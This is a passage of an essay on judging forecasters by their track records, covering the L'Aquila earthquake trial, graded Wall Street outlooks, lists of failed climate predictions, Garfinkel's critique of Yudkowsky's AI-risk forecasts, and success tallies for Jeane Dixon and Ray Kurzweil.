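Meredith Whitney, an analyst known for her warnings about banks before the crisis, later predicted widespread defaults on municipal bonds, which American local governments sell to borrow money. In 2011 the New York Times ran the headline "A seer on banks raises a furor on bonds". The widespread defaults didn't happen. FT Alphaville quotes the journalist Henry Blodget's defence that, right or wrong, Whitney had made the whole country aware that many towns, cities and states faced budget shortfalls, and had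 set dozens of analysts to work on the problem. In Murphy's terms, Blodget was defending the forecast's *value*, though its *quality* was still poor. A similar warning from an unknown analyst would probably have had less effect, which helps explain why reputations like Whitney's matter.

FT Alphaville points out that the consensus tends to miss even ordinary recessions, so it is unlikely to be a good guide to crises. Economists who stay close to the consensus can have small average errors mainly because little happens in most quarters.

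### The L'Aquila trial

On 6 April 2009 a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck the Italian city of L'Aquila and killed 309 people. Small tremors had shaken the area for months, and a government advisory commission had met there six days earlier to assess them. It concluded that a big earthquake was "unlikely", according to DW's *Italian court clears experts in quake trial*. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a civil protection official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that Italy's highest court upheld both decisions.

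Many people abroad thought the court had punished the scientists for failing to predict an earthquake, but the trial judge, Marco Billi, denied this. ScienceAlert reports that he called their risk analysis "superficial, approximate and generic", and he could fairly have said the same if the tremors had died away. So, at least officially, the court judged the analysis by the information available beforehand.

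But it's hard to apply such a standard fairly when the case exists only because of the disaster. Suppose that one swarm of tremors in a hundred ends in a major earthquake. A commission that calls a major earthquake "unlikely" every time will be right about the odds every time, but nobody will look into its work until a swarm ends in a major earthquake.

According to Science Chronicle (2016), Billi faulted the scientists for ignoring a 1995 paper that said a major earthquake was certain to strike L'Aquila by 2015. The paper was available in 2009, so it belongs in an ex ante judgement, but by the time of the trial everyone knew it had been right about L'Aquila. To decide how much weight it had deserved, the judge would have needed to know how often similar forecasts for other places had failed. Even someone who fully believed the paper in April 2009 would have expected the earthquake at some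 point in the nearly seven years that remained. If every week was equally likely, the chance of an earthquake in the next week was about 1 in 350. The tremors might have raised that chance, but the 1995 paper couldn't show by how much.

The appeal judges found the reasoning behind the convictions "uncertain and fallacious" and held that the scientists should not be blamed for their risk analysis. Cartlidge (2015), in *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*, reports that other scientists accused the judges of not understanding modern seismology, so the quality of the analysis is still in dispute.

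The case against De Bernardinis is stronger. According to Science Chronicle, the scientists had clearly raised the possibility of a major earthquake, but he overtly reassured the public. If so, he misreported the evidence and was at fault even before the earthquake struck. Officials elsewhere have no doubt given equally careless reassurance and faced no trial because nothing happened afterwards. That doesn't excuse De Bernardinis, but it means we can't tell from his trial whether he was unusually careless.

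### Grading 135 year-ahead outlooks

Every December, banks and consultancies publish outlooks for the coming year. In *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, Mouynes (2026) graded 135 outlooks from the past decade, published by 15 institutions including Goldman Sachs, Citi and the International Monetary Fund. Only about 22 (16%) named the event that later moved markets, and only three included an explanation of how it would affect an investor's portfolio. Mouynes runs a geopolitical advisory firm, so some of these institutions may be competitors, but the grading followed a public rubric and a second researcher independently scored every outlook.

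The 16% figure measures coverage. About five in six outlooks left out the thing that upset markets, which matters if investors read them to learn what might. There are a couple of reasons not to conclude from this that the forecasters were bad at judging risks.

The grader has to decide afterwards what "the event" was, and Mouynes doesn't explain in her article how she did this. In *Lessons from 2026*, Brooks (2026) counts three independent shocks in that year alone: the war with Iran, the AI bubble and the Federal Reserve's unexpectedly tough stance on interest rates. An outlook that included a warning about AI shares but didn't mention Iran would pass or fail depending on which shock the grader chose.

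The other problem is that a test which starts from the event ignores false alarms. Consider two imaginary firms over ten years, with one market-moving event in each year and no other warning coming true:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Risks named each year | 20 | 1 |
| Events named in ten years | 5 | 2 |
| Share of events that the firm named | 50% | 20% |
| Share of the firm's warnings that came true | 2.5% | 20% |

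Firm A easily wins on a test like Mouynes's, but an investor deciding whether to act on a warning would do much better to listen to Firm B. So 16% might be impressive if each outlook named two risks and feeble if each named thirty. The figure also needs a baseline, such as how often a list of the previous year's worries would have included the event.

Mouynes makes the general point well when discussing the lecturer Jiang Xueqin, who became famous online for clips in which he predicted the war between the United States and Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Mouynes replies that the prediction lacked a "denominator", because Jiang has made hundreds of predictions and most are unresolved or wrong. Judging the 16% by the same standard requires a count of all the risks that the 135 outlooks named and that did not happen.

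Her article gives a good example of an error that such a count would include. Most big banks forecast a recession for 2023 that never came, and investors who had moved into cash missed a rally in shares. Nobody could find this serious error by starting from dramatic events, because the recession didn't happen.

Other graders have started from the forecasts. Institutional Investor's *Does Anyone Care About Year Ahead Outlooks* examined nine firms' outlooks and found that only one of those that had predicted economic growth got it right. Kunimoto (2026), in *Nobody Knows Anything*, compared every original Goldman Sachs target for the S&P 500 share index since 2015 with where the index finished. The target was too low in 8 of 11 years and came within 3% only once. This test is narrower than Mouynes's, but it counts quiet years as well as dramatic ones and leaves the grader little choice about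 what to check.

The two approaches can give opposite impressions of the same year. By Brooks's count, 2026 had three separate shocks. Yet Padova (2026) reports in the Israeli newspaper Globes that it was one of the most predictable years on record for early forecasts of the S&P 500. A forecaster could miss every shock and still be nearly right about the index if the shocks partly offset each other.

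### Giving extra weight to disasters

There is still a good argument for judging forecasters mainly on extreme events. A few events cause most of the damage, and an economist who was accurate every year except 2008 missed the year when accuracy mattered most. Average error gives a small mistake in a calm year the same weight as an equally small mistake on the edge of a crisis. Denrell's interviewer similarly pointed out that one hit in the stock market can bring huge gains. Denrell agreed, but said that someone who relies heavily on the person who had the hit probably won't come out ahead.

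The argument justifies giving extra weight to forecasts about disasters. But these include forecasts of disasters that never happened and correct forecasts that there was nothing to worry about. If forecasters are judged only on the disasters that occurred, their best strategy is to predict one every year. How many false alarms are worth accepting to foresee one disaster depends on how much harm each false alarm does, but nobody can tell whether a forecaster raised too many without counting them.

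Studying a disaster can also show what went wrong, such as a gap in the warnings, without ranking the forecasters. The National Weather Service, for example, changed its criteria for hurricane warnings after criticism of how it had handled Hurricane Sandy in 2012.

A more awkward problem is that even a complete record contains too few very rare disasters to be much use. Suppose the chance of a financial collapse is 5% each year, and one forecaster always says 0% while another always says 5%. There is a 60% chance that ten years will pass without a collapse, which would give the first forecaster a perfect Brier score and the second a slightly worse one. If there is one collapse in twenty years, the second forecaster does better, but only slightly, with a score of 0.0475 against 0.05. Weighted scoring rules don't remove the problem. When Lerch and colleagues set the threshold so high that few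 or no outcomes passed it, the rules tended to give a better score to whichever forecast put a lower probability on an extreme, even when that forecast was worse.

When events are this rare, we have to judge forecasters largely by their reasons. Roubini described in 2006 how falling house prices would damage the financial system, and listeners could check parts of that account before anyone knew the outcome. Someone who simply predicted a crash every year would have given them no reasoning to check.

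## Lists of failed predictions

A *failure list* is a collection of predictions chosen because they did not come true. Fisher's plateau appears on many of them. Many failure lists are about climate science, including the *Failed Climate Prediction Timeline* on Watts Up With That?, a site that publishes criticism of mainstream climate science. The timeline starts in 1960 and was still being revised in December 2026. An earlier list on the same site, Watts's *The big list of failed climate predictions* (2014), began as a comment from a reader called Sasha. Eight years later, a copy went into the record of a US House of Representatives hearing.

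Even if every entry on a list of failed predictions is accurate, we learn very little about how often the forecaster is right, because nobody has counted the other predictions.

### The missing total

Suppose one forecaster has made 200 predictions and is right 90% of the time, while another has made 30 and is right a third of the time. Each would have about 20 misses, so a diligent critic could compile an equally long list for either.

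A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. Here it is

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{the forecaster is right a third of the time})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{the forecaster is right 90\% of the time})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence doesn't help at all.

| What the reader learns | Chance with the weak forecaster | Chance with the good forecaster | Likelihood ratio |
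|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction, drawn at random, failed | 67% | 10% | 6.7 |
| A critic found at least 20 failures | 58% | 53% | 1.1 |

(The second row allows for luck, since someone who averages 20 misses will sometimes have 17 or 24.)

A reader who had no idea which forecaster they were dealing with would be 52% confident that it was the weak one after seeing the critic's list. If they instead saw one prediction drawn at random, and it had failed, they would be 87% confident. One random miss is therefore better evidence than twenty selected by a critic. If the reader also learns that the twenty misses came from only 30 predictions, they can be almost certain that the forecaster is the weak one, because someone who is right 90% of the time has less than one chance in a trillion of doing that badly.

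A rough idea of how many forecasts someone has made is often enough to interpret a list of their failures. Four failures are informative if the person has published only five forecasts. But the length of a list also depends on how much the forecaster has said in public and how long the critic spent looking, and people who never commit to a prediction will not appear on one.

*Some Failed Climate Predictions* (Javier, 2017), a guest post on Andy May's blog, says that its list "shows that consensus climate science usually gets things wrong", but also that "To qualify for this list, the prediction must have failed". "Usually" means more than half the time, and a list of failures can't support that claim without a count of the successes. Javier adds a second list, of things that climate scientists should have predicted and didn't, such as the greening of much of the planet. This makes the problem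 worse, because there is no limit to the things a person has failed to predict.

### What can happen to a prediction on its way into a list

Compilers also tend to change the predictions, usually without meaning to. Readers can check this in Javier's list because its entries give enough of the original wording.

A lot of the trouble with these lists comes from dates. In 1989 the UN official Noel Brown said that rising seas could wipe out entire nations if the warming trend was not reversed by 2000. That year was the deadline for reversing the trend, not for the nations to disappear, but Javier answers with tide-gauge readings from 1992 to 2010. In 1981 the NASA scientist James Hansen said that warming in the next century might be enough to melt the West Antarctic ice, "eventually" raising the sea by 15 to 20 feet. Javier spreads this rise evenly over a hundred years and so expects four feet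 in the first 25 years. He finds three inches and calls the prediction more than 94% wrong so far.

Other entries were not yet due when the list appeared in 2017, including predictions about Arctic ice in 2030 and food production in 2060. Javier counts such a prediction as failed once only a drastic change could make it come true. That is reasonable for a 35-year forecast with eight years left, but much less so for one with 43 years left. Sou (2017), a blogger who writes against climate sceptics, joked that Javier's publishers were claiming to have a time machine. HotWhopper (2014), the same blog, had similarly complained that most of the quotations in the list that reached Congress were about 2030 to 2100, or about things that were already happening.

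The conditions attached to a prediction also get lost. Many climate projections apply only if emissions follow a certain path or the climate has a certain sensitivity to carbon dioxide. *Verification of IPCC Temperature Forecasts 1990, 1995, 2001, and 2007* (Pielke, 2008) plotted three curves from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Some readers took the curves for the upper and lower bounds of one forecast, but they were three separate forecasts, each for a different sensitivity.

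Javier's entry on the IPCC's 1990 warming forecast is one of the stronger ones. The IPCC predicted that under "Business as Usual" emissions the world would warm by 0.3°C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5. Javier reports warming of 0.12 to 0.19°C per decade, which is below that range, and adds that carbon dioxide emissions followed the scenario. However, the scenario also covered other greenhouse gases, and Javier doesn't say what happened to those.

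One could avoid the problem by leaving out conditional projections. The blog Fabius Maximus (2018) called for a comprehensive list of climate forecasts, limited to events with a date and a checkable source. It left out projections based on emissions scenarios because there were too many of them. This rule is clear and, to its credit, doesn't depend on whether the forecasts came true, but it excludes much of what climate modellers publish.

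**Double counting** makes a list longer without adding any failures. Javier lists the same 2001 IPCC statement, that milder winters will bring fewer heavy snowstorms, under both "winter" and "snow". The 1990 forecast of 0.3°C per decade and a forecast of about 1°C by 2025 are separate entries, although warming at 0.3°C per decade from 1990 would reach about 1°C by 2025. Three more entries appear to repeat a single estimate of 50 million or more environmental refugees by 2010.

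The wording of the entries also matters. The snow entries include climate scientist David Viner's remark in 2000 that "Children just aren't going to know what snow is", which is much more memorable and much easier to refute than the IPCC's sentence about snowstorms from the following year. Javier also counts a 1987 statement, second-hand from the biologist Paul Ehrlich, that climate-induced famines *could possibly* kill a billion people by 2020. A critic can fairly complain that such a statement is almost impossible to get wrong, but then it belongs with the predictions that nobody can resolve, not with the misses.

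Finally, it isn't always clear who the forecaster is. Javier counts it as a failure when climate scientists predict both one thing and its opposite, as when one said that warming would make the Earth spin faster and another said that it was making the Earth spin slower. If these claims really conflict, at least one is wrong, but the other may well be right. Climate scientists at RealClimate (2015) once offered to bet against some of their colleagues' forecasts for the coming decade, partly because they feared that a failure would damage the whole field's credibility. Nobody took the bet, which they say they would have won. It would be odd to list that failure as something "climate science" got wrong, since other climate scientists had offered to bet against the forecasts.

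Even so, a fair number of Javier's entries are real errors. One scientist predicted that the Arctic Ocean would be free of summer ice by 2013, and another predicted 2015 or 2016, but the ice is still there. The IPCC reported in 2007 that Himalayan glaciers would very probably vanish by 2035, and withdrew the claim in 2010. We still don't know what share of the field's predictions these errors represent.

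### Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's predictions

A failure list can be much more careful than this and still run into the missing total. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and did more than almost anyone to spread the idea that AI might kill everyone. By 2022 he was saying that it almost certainly would. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, worried that people were adopting this estimate because of who had made it. His post gives six examples of what he considers overconfidence:

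1. In an essay last updated in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010", and thought that it would probably lead to extinction unless superhuman AI came first.
2. In 2001 he apparently thought that his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
3. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a small team with little computing power to make an AI that would abruptly improve itself and transform the world.
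4. By the early 2010s he was treating the arguments for AI risk as close to decisive, and he later recalled having put the chance of doom at around 50%.
5. In the mid-2010s he relied on "coherence arguments", which use theorems about rational choice to infer how advanced AI will behave.
6. He had not, as far as Garfinkel knew, publicly taken this record into account.

Only the first two are predictions whose dates have passed. In the next three, Garfinkel holds, without relying on how things turned out, that Yudkowsky was more confident than his arguments justified. The last isn't about a prediction.

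Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" in a heading and wrote that a more comprehensive overview "would surely give a more positive impression". He still thought people should read Yudkowsky's arguments and take AI risk very seriously, but shouldn't defer to his estimates more than to those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

Garfinkel knowingly cherry-picks. He says this is normally a bad practice, but fair when someone already has a very high reputation and often draws attention to their own successes. A month earlier, in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) had criticised Yudkowsky for claiming this kind of credit. Jotto999 wanted forecasts to be registered in advance, unambiguous and numerical, with enough of them to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

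I think Garfinkel's answer works for readers who have heard only about the successes, since they don't know about the failures. But combining one side's list of hits with the other's list of misses doesn't produce a complete record, because it leaves out the predictions that neither side found useful.

### The objections

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the discussion site LessWrong, wrote a long reply. He thought the title led readers to expect a balanced study of how far to trust Yudkowsky, while the post made the case against him. Garfinkel said he had chosen a bland title to keep tempers down, and pointed to his warnings about cherry-picking. Those warnings are hard to miss, so this objection seems weak to me. Habryka's better point was that he could write an even more damaging post about any other leading figure in effective altruism, the movement in which most of this discussion took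 place. If that is true, the likelihood ratio is again 1, and the existence of such a post is no evidence about Yudkowsky in particular.

The **age of the 1999 essay** drew the most irritation. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he last updated it, and a commenter thought he had written the nanotechnology passage at around 17. Habryka compared using it to digging up somebody's school essays, and listed some of his own teenage opinions, including that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. Garfinkel replied that few teenagers spend years of their working lives on such an opinion and start an organisation because of it. He also thought the old prediction was strikingly similar to the new one, since in both, an emerging technology would probably kill everyone soon.

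The similarity partly solves the problem of the missing total. Nobody knows how many predictions Yudkowsky has made in total, but he can't have made very many predictions that a new technology would end the world. If nanotechnology and AI are the only two cases, a failure in one of them is half of the relevant record. But Garfinkel chose this category after seeing what was in it, and two cases are a very small sample.

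It also isn't clear how much of the nanotechnology prediction failed. The date was wrong, but Yudkowsky had offered it as "my own guess". He called it a "virtual certainty" that somebody would deliberately misuse the technology once it existed, and that claim remains untested because the technology still doesn't exist.

One commenter raised a stranger objection, that the failure of an extinction forecast shouldn't count at all because nobody would be around to record a success. Another replied with a story about two captives in a room. One captive is sure that a device in the corner is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding each minute. Twelve hours later they are both alive, and he starts to worry about the light fitting. His friend should obviously trust him less than before, and the first commenter more or less gave up the objection. It is still partly right, because predictions of extinction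 can appear only on lists of failures.

Habryka and others also complained that the list left out hedges. The post doesn't mention that the passage from 2001 called its dates only a guess. In the debate example, Garfinkel writes that Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of a hundred billion billion in not much more than a week. Yudkowsky's actual reply to Hanson, given in a footnote, was that this "doesn't sound right" except perhaps for the last stage, after some years of slower progress. Garfinkel was careful enough to print the full quotation, and he is right that the prediction is extreme either way, but he put the more startling version in the main text.

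Several commenters raised **omitted successes**, saying that Yudkowsky had recognised the danger of AI when hardly anyone else did. Some added that original thinkers always have mixed records. Garfinkel agreed that many people had moved towards Yudkowsky's view, but not that this showed his probabilities were accurate. If someone puts the chance of nuclear war within five years at 50%, and a crisis then leads everyone else to raise their estimate from 1% to 5%, the pessimist noticed something important, but 50% may still have been much too high. The danger from AI has neither come to pass nor gone away, so nobody can yet count his warning as a hit.

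Yudkowsky didn't have time to check the post before it appeared, so his defenders answered largely from what he had already written. He had disowned his work from before 2003 and published a series of essays about his youthful mistakes. He had also mocked his younger self as "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 expected superhuman AI in 2020 and a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. Habryka took passages like this as a plain admission of error. Garfinkel thought the essays mostly explained why Yudkowsky had been slow to see the danger of AI, and he could find nothing about what Yudkowsky had learned from the failed dates. But Habryka had a good answer about the later examples, which was that Yudkowsky still believes those arguments and so can hardly call them mistakes.

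Garfinkel later accepted in the comments that he had not properly supported his central claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky, and that he should have either defended it or called the post "some evidence". In hindsight, he would have added caveats to the example about coherence arguments or dropped it. He explained that after reading a lot of old material, he had formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and had picked the examples that came to mind. When he realised that he couldn't show they were representative, he labelled them cherry-picked.

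Garfinkel still thought that the examples suggested "a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions". Habryka objected that the two clear examples came from the same early stage of Yudkowsky's career, and I think he is right. Two failed predictions from someone's early twenties can't establish a lifelong tendency. Only people who already agree with Garfinkel about the arguments will find the later examples persuasive.

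### Who won the 2008 debate?

Later events bear most on the third example. Yudkowsky had imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", a project that would suddenly overtake everyone with a few deep insights and modest computers. Hanson expected progress to be slower and more widely shared, and to depend more on computing power and accumulated knowledge.

Garfinkel thought that Hanson's side fitted the following decade better, because AI had come to depend on huge amounts of computing power and data. The writer Gwern Branwen was amazed that anyone could think so. He thought modern AI was striking because a few dozen lines of general-purpose code could take over one field after another. Hanson had instead favoured many small systems, each built for its own problem. Garfinkel conceded that Hanson had also praised CYC, a project that now looked like a dead end.

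Habryka cited the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as saying that Hanson's predictions looked particularly bad. Christiano corrected him, explaining that he had said this about Hanson's *timelines* but thought Hanson looked better on whether progress would be gradual and widely spread. A member of MIRI's staff said that Yudkowsky had underestimated how much computing power AI would need and overestimated the importance of self-improvement, but that his broader picture was sound. Yudkowsky himself had said in 2021 that AI had advanced much faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson.

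So "Yudkowsky lost the debate" and "Yudkowsky won the debate" could each go on a list, depending on which part the compiler had in mind. Here is how the parts look to me in late 2026:

| Question | How it looks in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Would a small team with modest computers build the leading AI? | No. The strongest systems need enormous data centres, so this is a miss for Yudkowsky. |
| Would general systems beat specialised ones? | Largely yes, which favours Yudkowsky. |
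| Would progress be gradual and shared? | Progress has been very fast, but it has taken years and involved several rival companies, which is closer to Hanson. |
| Will AI that improves AI cause a sudden leap? | Undecided. AI now does part of the research, but no single project has leapt ahead of the world. |

The general arguments for AI risk, including the coherence arguments, remain in dispute, and no event so far could count as resolving them.

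The failed prediction of superhuman AI by 2020 looks different now from how it did in 2022. One commenter argued that someone who gave that date in 1999 was much closer to the truth than the many people who thought the idea ridiculous. The commenter was guessing at what those people would have said, but it is fair to compare a forecast with what others expected at the time. If such an AI arrives before 2040, an estimate of 2020 will have been closer than an estimate of 2060. The prediction that Yudkowsky's own team would build it by about 2010 has failed regardless of when it arrives.

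### Checking a defined set of climate projections

A better way to judge climate models is to decide which projections count before checking how accurate they were. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) did this by looking for published model projections of global average temperature that also stated the future changes in greenhouse gases and other influences they were based on. It found 17 such projections, from 14 models published between 1970 and 2007, and compared them with the temperatures measured afterwards.

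Ten of the 17 projections matched the observations. Hausfather and colleagues then corrected for modellers' assumptions about how much greenhouse gas people would emit, which is not a question about physics. Suppose a model projects 1°C of warming from two units of extra heating, but the world gets only 1.4 units and warms by 0.7°C. The temperature forecast was too high, but the model was exactly right that each unit causes 0.5°C of warming. By this measure, 14 of the 17 matched.

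Someone who planned a sea wall around one of the projections would care about the ten, because a wrong guess about emissions does as much harm as wrong physics. Someone deciding whether to trust the physics in the next model would care about the fourteen. The correction is fair because the modellers stated their assumptions in advance, and because it can also count against a model whose errors about emissions and physics cancelled out.

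A list of failed predictions can mislead readers if it leaves out why each one failed. For example, the middle scenario in Hansen's 1988 climate projections gave too much warming, largely because methane and the refrigerant gases called CFCs increased more slowly than he assumed. A list could accurately include that scenario, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the model had greatly exaggerated the climate's response.

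The study has limits too. Several of the 17 projections are different scenarios run on the same model, so there are fewer than 17 independent tests. One of its authors heads the NASA institute where Hansen did his work. And it covers only average temperature, so it doesn't refute most of Javier's entries, which are about things like snow, crops and refugees. It does refute the claim that climate science "usually gets things wrong", at least for average temperature, the quantity at the centre of the argument.

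In 2025, Törnqvist and colleagues published a newer check, this one of a sea-level projection. In the mid-1990s, the IPCC's central projection was that sea level would rise almost 8 cm over the next 30 years, and it actually rose about 9 cm. The total was close, but the reasoning behind it was somewhat less accurate, because the IPCC had underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm.

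Readers of a tally need to know the rule for including predictions as well as the final score. Econlib (2008) describes a tally by Douglas Hoyt, who gave climate models 1 correct prediction, 27 wrong ones and 4 that he couldn't call either way. The Econlib writer found some of the failures damning, but would have scored many more as ties and removed others, such as those about hurricanes, because in the writer's view the models made no predictions about them. Hoyt's 1 out of 32 and Hausfather and colleagues' 14 out of 17 differ mainly because of what each of them decided to count.

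### What a failure list can establish

One verified entry shows that a forecaster made a mistake, which refutes any claim that they never do. Garfinkel's first two examples, for instance, show that Yudkowsky's technological forecasts have not all come true. An entry can also point to something worth fixing. The IPCC's claim about Himalayan glaciers rested on a source that had not been peer reviewed, and according to Javier an IPCC author had warned in 2006 that it was wrong. Both faults existed before anyone remeasured the glaciers, so they are better evidence of bad judgement than the failed prediction is.

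A list can also show overconfidence if the forecaster stated a high probability. Someone who calls things 99% certain should be wrong about one time in a hundred, so we would expect five misses from 500 such predictions. If they can't possibly have made that many, they were too sure of themselves, however good the rest of their record. Five misses on things they called 70% likely would take only about 17 predictions, which almost any commentator has made. Not knowing the total number of predictions therefore matters least when the forecaster claimed to be nearly certain, and most for entries like Yudkowsky's 2010, which he had called a guess.

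## Lists of successful predictions

A *success list* is a collection of predictions chosen because they came true. Forecasters use these lists to advertise their next predictions, and journalists like them because a correct prediction makes a good story. Some compilers leave out the misses. Others include every prediction but count the doubtful ones as hits, which has much the same effect.

### The Jeane Dixon effect

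The American astrologer Jeane Dixon became famous after President Kennedy was assassinated in 1963, when people recalled a May 1956 item in Parade magazine. It reported her view that a Democrat would win the 1960 election and would "be assassinated or die in office though not necessarily in his first term". According to The Straight Dope, USA Today's obituary of Dixon in 1997 stated that her prediction about Kennedy had come true.

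Jeane Dixon's prediction that a Democrat would win the 1960 election and die in office didn't name Kennedy, and it wasn't as bold as it sounds. The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Jeane Dixon & the Jeane Dixon effect* gives odds of only 7 to 3 against a death in office, because three of the ten presidents since 1900 had died in office. If a Democrat had an even chance of winning, the whole prediction had roughly a 15% chance of coming true. In 1960, Dixon also predicted that Kennedy would lose. Anyone who predicts both results of an election is sure to be right once, and after the assassination people remembered only her first prediction.

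They also forgot that she had predicted a world war in 1958, a Soviet victory in the race to the moon and a cure for cancer in 1967. Sky History adds that she expected the union leader Walter Reuther to become president. It credits the mathematician John Allen Paulos with naming the *Jeane Dixon effect*, the media's tendency to publicise a psychic's few correct predictions and forget the far more numerous wrong ones. This can happen without anyone lying. Someone who made 200 predictions, each with a 15% chance of success, would get about 30 right by luck, enough for a magazine profile.

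### How Kurzweil counted 86%

The inventor Ray Kurzweil believes that information technology improves exponentially and is therefore partly predictable. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009 in some detail. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded 147 predictions from it himself:

| Kurzweil's verdict | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 115 | 78% |
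| Essentially correct | 12 | 8% |
| Partially correct | 17 | 12% |
| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

The top two rows add up to 127 predictions, or 86%, a figure that Kurzweil's admirers often repeat. Unlike Dixon's admirers, Kurzweil counted his misses. He was answering critics who had picked out a few failures, and he fairly objected that one of them had listed five false predictions and three accurate ones while ignoring nearly all the rest. He was right to reply with a full count, but he graded his predictions generously.

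The predictions that Kurzweil calls "essentially correct" are mostly ones that came true late. He argues that a delay of a year or two hardly matters, because his critics expect him to be wrong by decades or centuries. He has a bet with the computing pioneer Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass for human in conversation by 2029. If one does so in 2033, Kapor will win the money, but Kurzweil thinks his vision of the future will still have been right. This argument has some merit, since people who believed him would be better prepared than people who believed it would never happen. But Kurzweil also says that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and that he took up forecasting to time his own projects, so an inventor who relied on his dates would have good reason to count a late prediction as a miss.

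Even the number of predictions is uncertain. In January 2010 Kurzweil told a blogger that the book contained 108 predictions for 2009 and that 102 of them (94%) were correct or essentially correct, according to John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). By October, Kurzweil's count was 147. The researcher Stuart Armstrong counted 63 paragraphs of predictions in the chapter on 2009 and later split the predictions into 172 statements.

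Splitting a prediction can add a hit when it combines a bold claim with a safe one. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong first graded this as a single prediction, and it failed. After he split it in two, a volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true.

### Other people's grades for Kurzweil

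For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong recruited nine volunteers to grade the 172 statements on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their verdicts, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". For a second group, recruited through a site called Youtopia, the figures were 30% and 57%. Armstrong had allowed predictions until the end of 2011 to come true, so a delay of a year or two can't explain why his volunteers found only half as many hits as Kurzweil. He had also told them not to mark down trivial predictions, but not to give ambiguous ones the benefit of the doubt.

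Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". That seems fair for Kurzweil's ten-year forecasts, but his twenty-year forecasts did much worse. In Armstrong's follow-up, *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), volunteers found more than half of them strongly wrong.

The figure most easily quoted against the 86% is the writer Dan Luu's 7%. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had repeated the 86% figure and cited a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions in support. Luu graded that list and found 4 hits among the 59 predictions clear enough to grade, or 7 among 62 on a looser count. Because the list is a different set from Kurzweil's 147, with dates from 1985 to 2019 and in Wikipedia's wording, Luu did not regrade the 147. His result does refute Diamandis, who offered the list as evidence.

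Luu also distrusts the volunteers' totals, on the grounds that most volunteers graded only some of the predictions and chose those arbitrarily. This is a reasonable worry in general, but each of the nine volunteers worked through the statements in a separate random order, and they departed from it only three times in 531 gradings. Giving each volunteer equal weight changed the result very little. With so few volunteers, 42% is still a rough estimate, but it is better than Kurzweil's.

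### Different verdicts on the same words

The individual predictions show where these gaps come from. Armstrong's verdicts here come from a random sample of ten paragraphs that he graded himself before recruiting anyone. Luu graded Wikipedia's slightly different wording of the predictions.

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil | Other graders |
|---|---|---|
| Cables are disappearing | Correct | Armstrong: weakly true; Luu: no |
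| People use displays built into eyeglasses | Correct | Luu: no |
| Computers range in size from rings and pins to thin books | Essentially correct | Luu: no |
| Dictation software produces most text | Partially correct | Armstrong: false |

Kurzweil points out that he never said cables would be gone by 2009. Luu replies that they hadn't come close to disappearing even in 2022. Kurzweil takes "are disappearing" to mean that cables were becoming less common, while Luu takes it to mean that they would be nearly gone, and the wording allows both readings. In the book's next sentence, Kurzweil predicts more definitely that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard would communicate wirelessly. A reader who checked these five against the technology of the time thought he was clearly right only about microphones.

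The eyeglass displays did exist, and Kurzweil notes that he never said they would be common. Luu argues that a few specialised users aren't enough, because pilots were already wearing head-mounted displays in 1999. Rennie makes a similar argument in IEEE Spectrum about Kurzweil's 2005 claim that "computers will disappear" by 2010. If this only meant that smaller devices would take over many of computers' functions, much of Kurzweil's audience may already have had such a device in their pockets. A prediction can't count as a hit under a generous reading that was already true when the prediction was made.

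In the case of dictation, Kurzweil and Armstrong agree on the main fact. Kurzweil accepts that software did not produce the majority of text, but gives himself partial credit because good dictation apps had just appeared. (To be fair to him, his 86% does not include partially correct predictions.)

A strict grader can also go wrong. One prediction for 2019 was that massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms, which are programs that imitate natural selection, would be in wide use. Luu marked it wrong because of the "and". But neural nets had taken over much of AI by then, and a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought that people in 1999 would have dismissed the idea. Anyone who believed the prediction in 1999 would have been wrong about genetic algorithms but well ahead of most people on neural nets, the half that mattered.

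Some clearly correct predictions deserve little credit. Luu counts the prediction that cochlear implants would be widely used in 2019 as correct, but implant rates had simply kept growing slowly. Admirers praise Kurzweil for predicting in 1990 that people would use networked computers for everyday tasks. Rennie points out that the French were already doing this in 1987, on nearly three million terminals.

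### Credit for vague warnings

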